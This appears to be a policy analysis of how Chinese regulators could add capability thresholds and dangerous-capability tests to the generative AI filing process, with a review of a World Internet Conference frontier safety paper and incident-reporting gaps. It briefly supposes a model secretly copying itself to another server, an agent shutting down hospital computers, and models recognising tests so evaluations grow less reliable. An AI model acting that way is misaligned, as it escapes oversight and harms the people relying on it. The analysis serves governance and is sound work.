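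Regulators would enforce the safety policies through the filing process for generative AI. A developer already submits documents on its training data and monitoring plans, and would add a safety policy with several thresholds above the current model's level. It already tests the model for 31 listed risks, and would add tests for catastrophic risks, such as the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. Regulators could let developers set their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at fixed levels.

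The existing emergency documents support this plan less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But the National Emergency Response Plan does not include AI safety among the types of emergency it defines. It mentions AI safety only in a long list of things officials should monitor, which also includes plant pests and unusual financial activity.

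That list of emergencies includes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, grouped with accidents, and the CAC coordinates the response to them. An AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers would therefore count as a cybersecurity incident under the plan, but a model that secretly copied itself to another server might not count until it caused some damage.

TC260 also published an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories, such as content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Their severity depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and how much a business has lost. The guide therefore ranks incidents by their effects, which is sensible for deciding how large a response they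 need. A capability threshold is meant to apply earlier, when a model could cause serious harm but has not yet done so.

This gap is the best argument for the proposal by Zhang and colleagues, which would give officials something to act on before an accident, in a system they already know how to run. The proposal also does well on the three questions. It treats catastrophic AI risks as a kind of emergency, which the state already prepares for, and it adds to a test that companies already take. The CAC could refuse to register a model whose developer had not complied. The wording also fits, since the emergency plan's general requirements include the holistic national security concept and the coordination of development and security.

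Filing's main weakness is that it does not cover internal use and may not cover a release of weights. A pre-launch test also comes too late to warn officials about what happened during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future AI law could impose the same duties, which would solve this problem if the law covered models before release.

Officials would also have to consider the incentives that thresholds create. A company that sets its own threshold will be tempted to set it high if crossing it can delay a launch. If the CAC sets the threshold, companies may train their models to pass the specific test it uses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge similar problems and add that safety policies work best against dangers that people have anticipated.

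There is perhaps a 30% chance that the filing process will include some test for a dangerous ability by the end of 2027. Hacking is the most likely subject, because officials already worry about it and CAICT has a way to measure it. A requirement to publish thresholds is less likely, since it would commit both companies and officials to delaying future models before they know how valuable those models are.

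### What the World Internet Conference recommends

Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax were among the contributors to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which goes further than those companies' own pledges. The paper was published by the World Internet Conference, which runs the Wuzhen summit, and academics from China and Britain led the work. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, three of the companies that took visible safety steps in the autumn, are not among the contributors. The recommendations do not commit any of the contributing companies, because a disclaimer says they do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

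The contributors recommend different responses to different dangers. For harm that could spread widely and be hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set capability thresholds in advance. They also want people to be able to take over from a system, reduce its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. The test results could lead a developer to strengthen safeguards, restrict use or postpone deployment.

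The recommendations also cover research that could lead to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance across important fields. Developers should approach this research "cautiously until adequate safety and controllability have been established". This is probably the closest that staff from large Chinese AI companies have come to supporting a conditional pause in a public document. But the wording does not require developers to stop, and the contributors do not say who would decide whether safety and controllability were adequate.

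They are more practical about verification and suggest three levels of checking, because outsiders cannot tell from a company's statements alone whether it has put its safeguards in place. An assessor could review the company's commitments and records, test how its models and systems behave, or use technical methods such as hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence about the software it is running.

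Chinese regulators already review records during filing, so this is easier for them than testing models' behaviour or using hardware attestation. Testing behaviour would reveal more, but it becomes less reliable when models can recognise a test. Hardware attestation might show whether chips were training a model, which could one day help to verify a pause, but it has been proposed only as something to explore.

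The assessment also covered how well 24 countries, including China, had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for exchanging information and holding exercises across borders. These figures describe the whole group, so they do not show that China is especially weak. The assessment also relied on public information and may have missed confidential reporting between companies and officials.

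The weakness matters more as incidents accumulate. An OECD monitor cited by World Internet Conference contributors recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. The count for the first eight months of 2026 passed the 2025 total. Some of the rise may come from greater press attention, but a regulator that relies on press reports will miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Some foreign governments have set reporting deadlines. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents.

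The document suggests that governments use companies' safety commitments and verification records when they buy AI systems, which could change several of the forecasts in the table. Chinese ministries and state-owned enterprises are important customers, so a company that ignores a voluntary pledge might still publish a system card or pay for an outside evaluation to win a contract. If state buyers began asking for evidence on hacking or shutdown in large tenders, the estimates for both measures would be too low.
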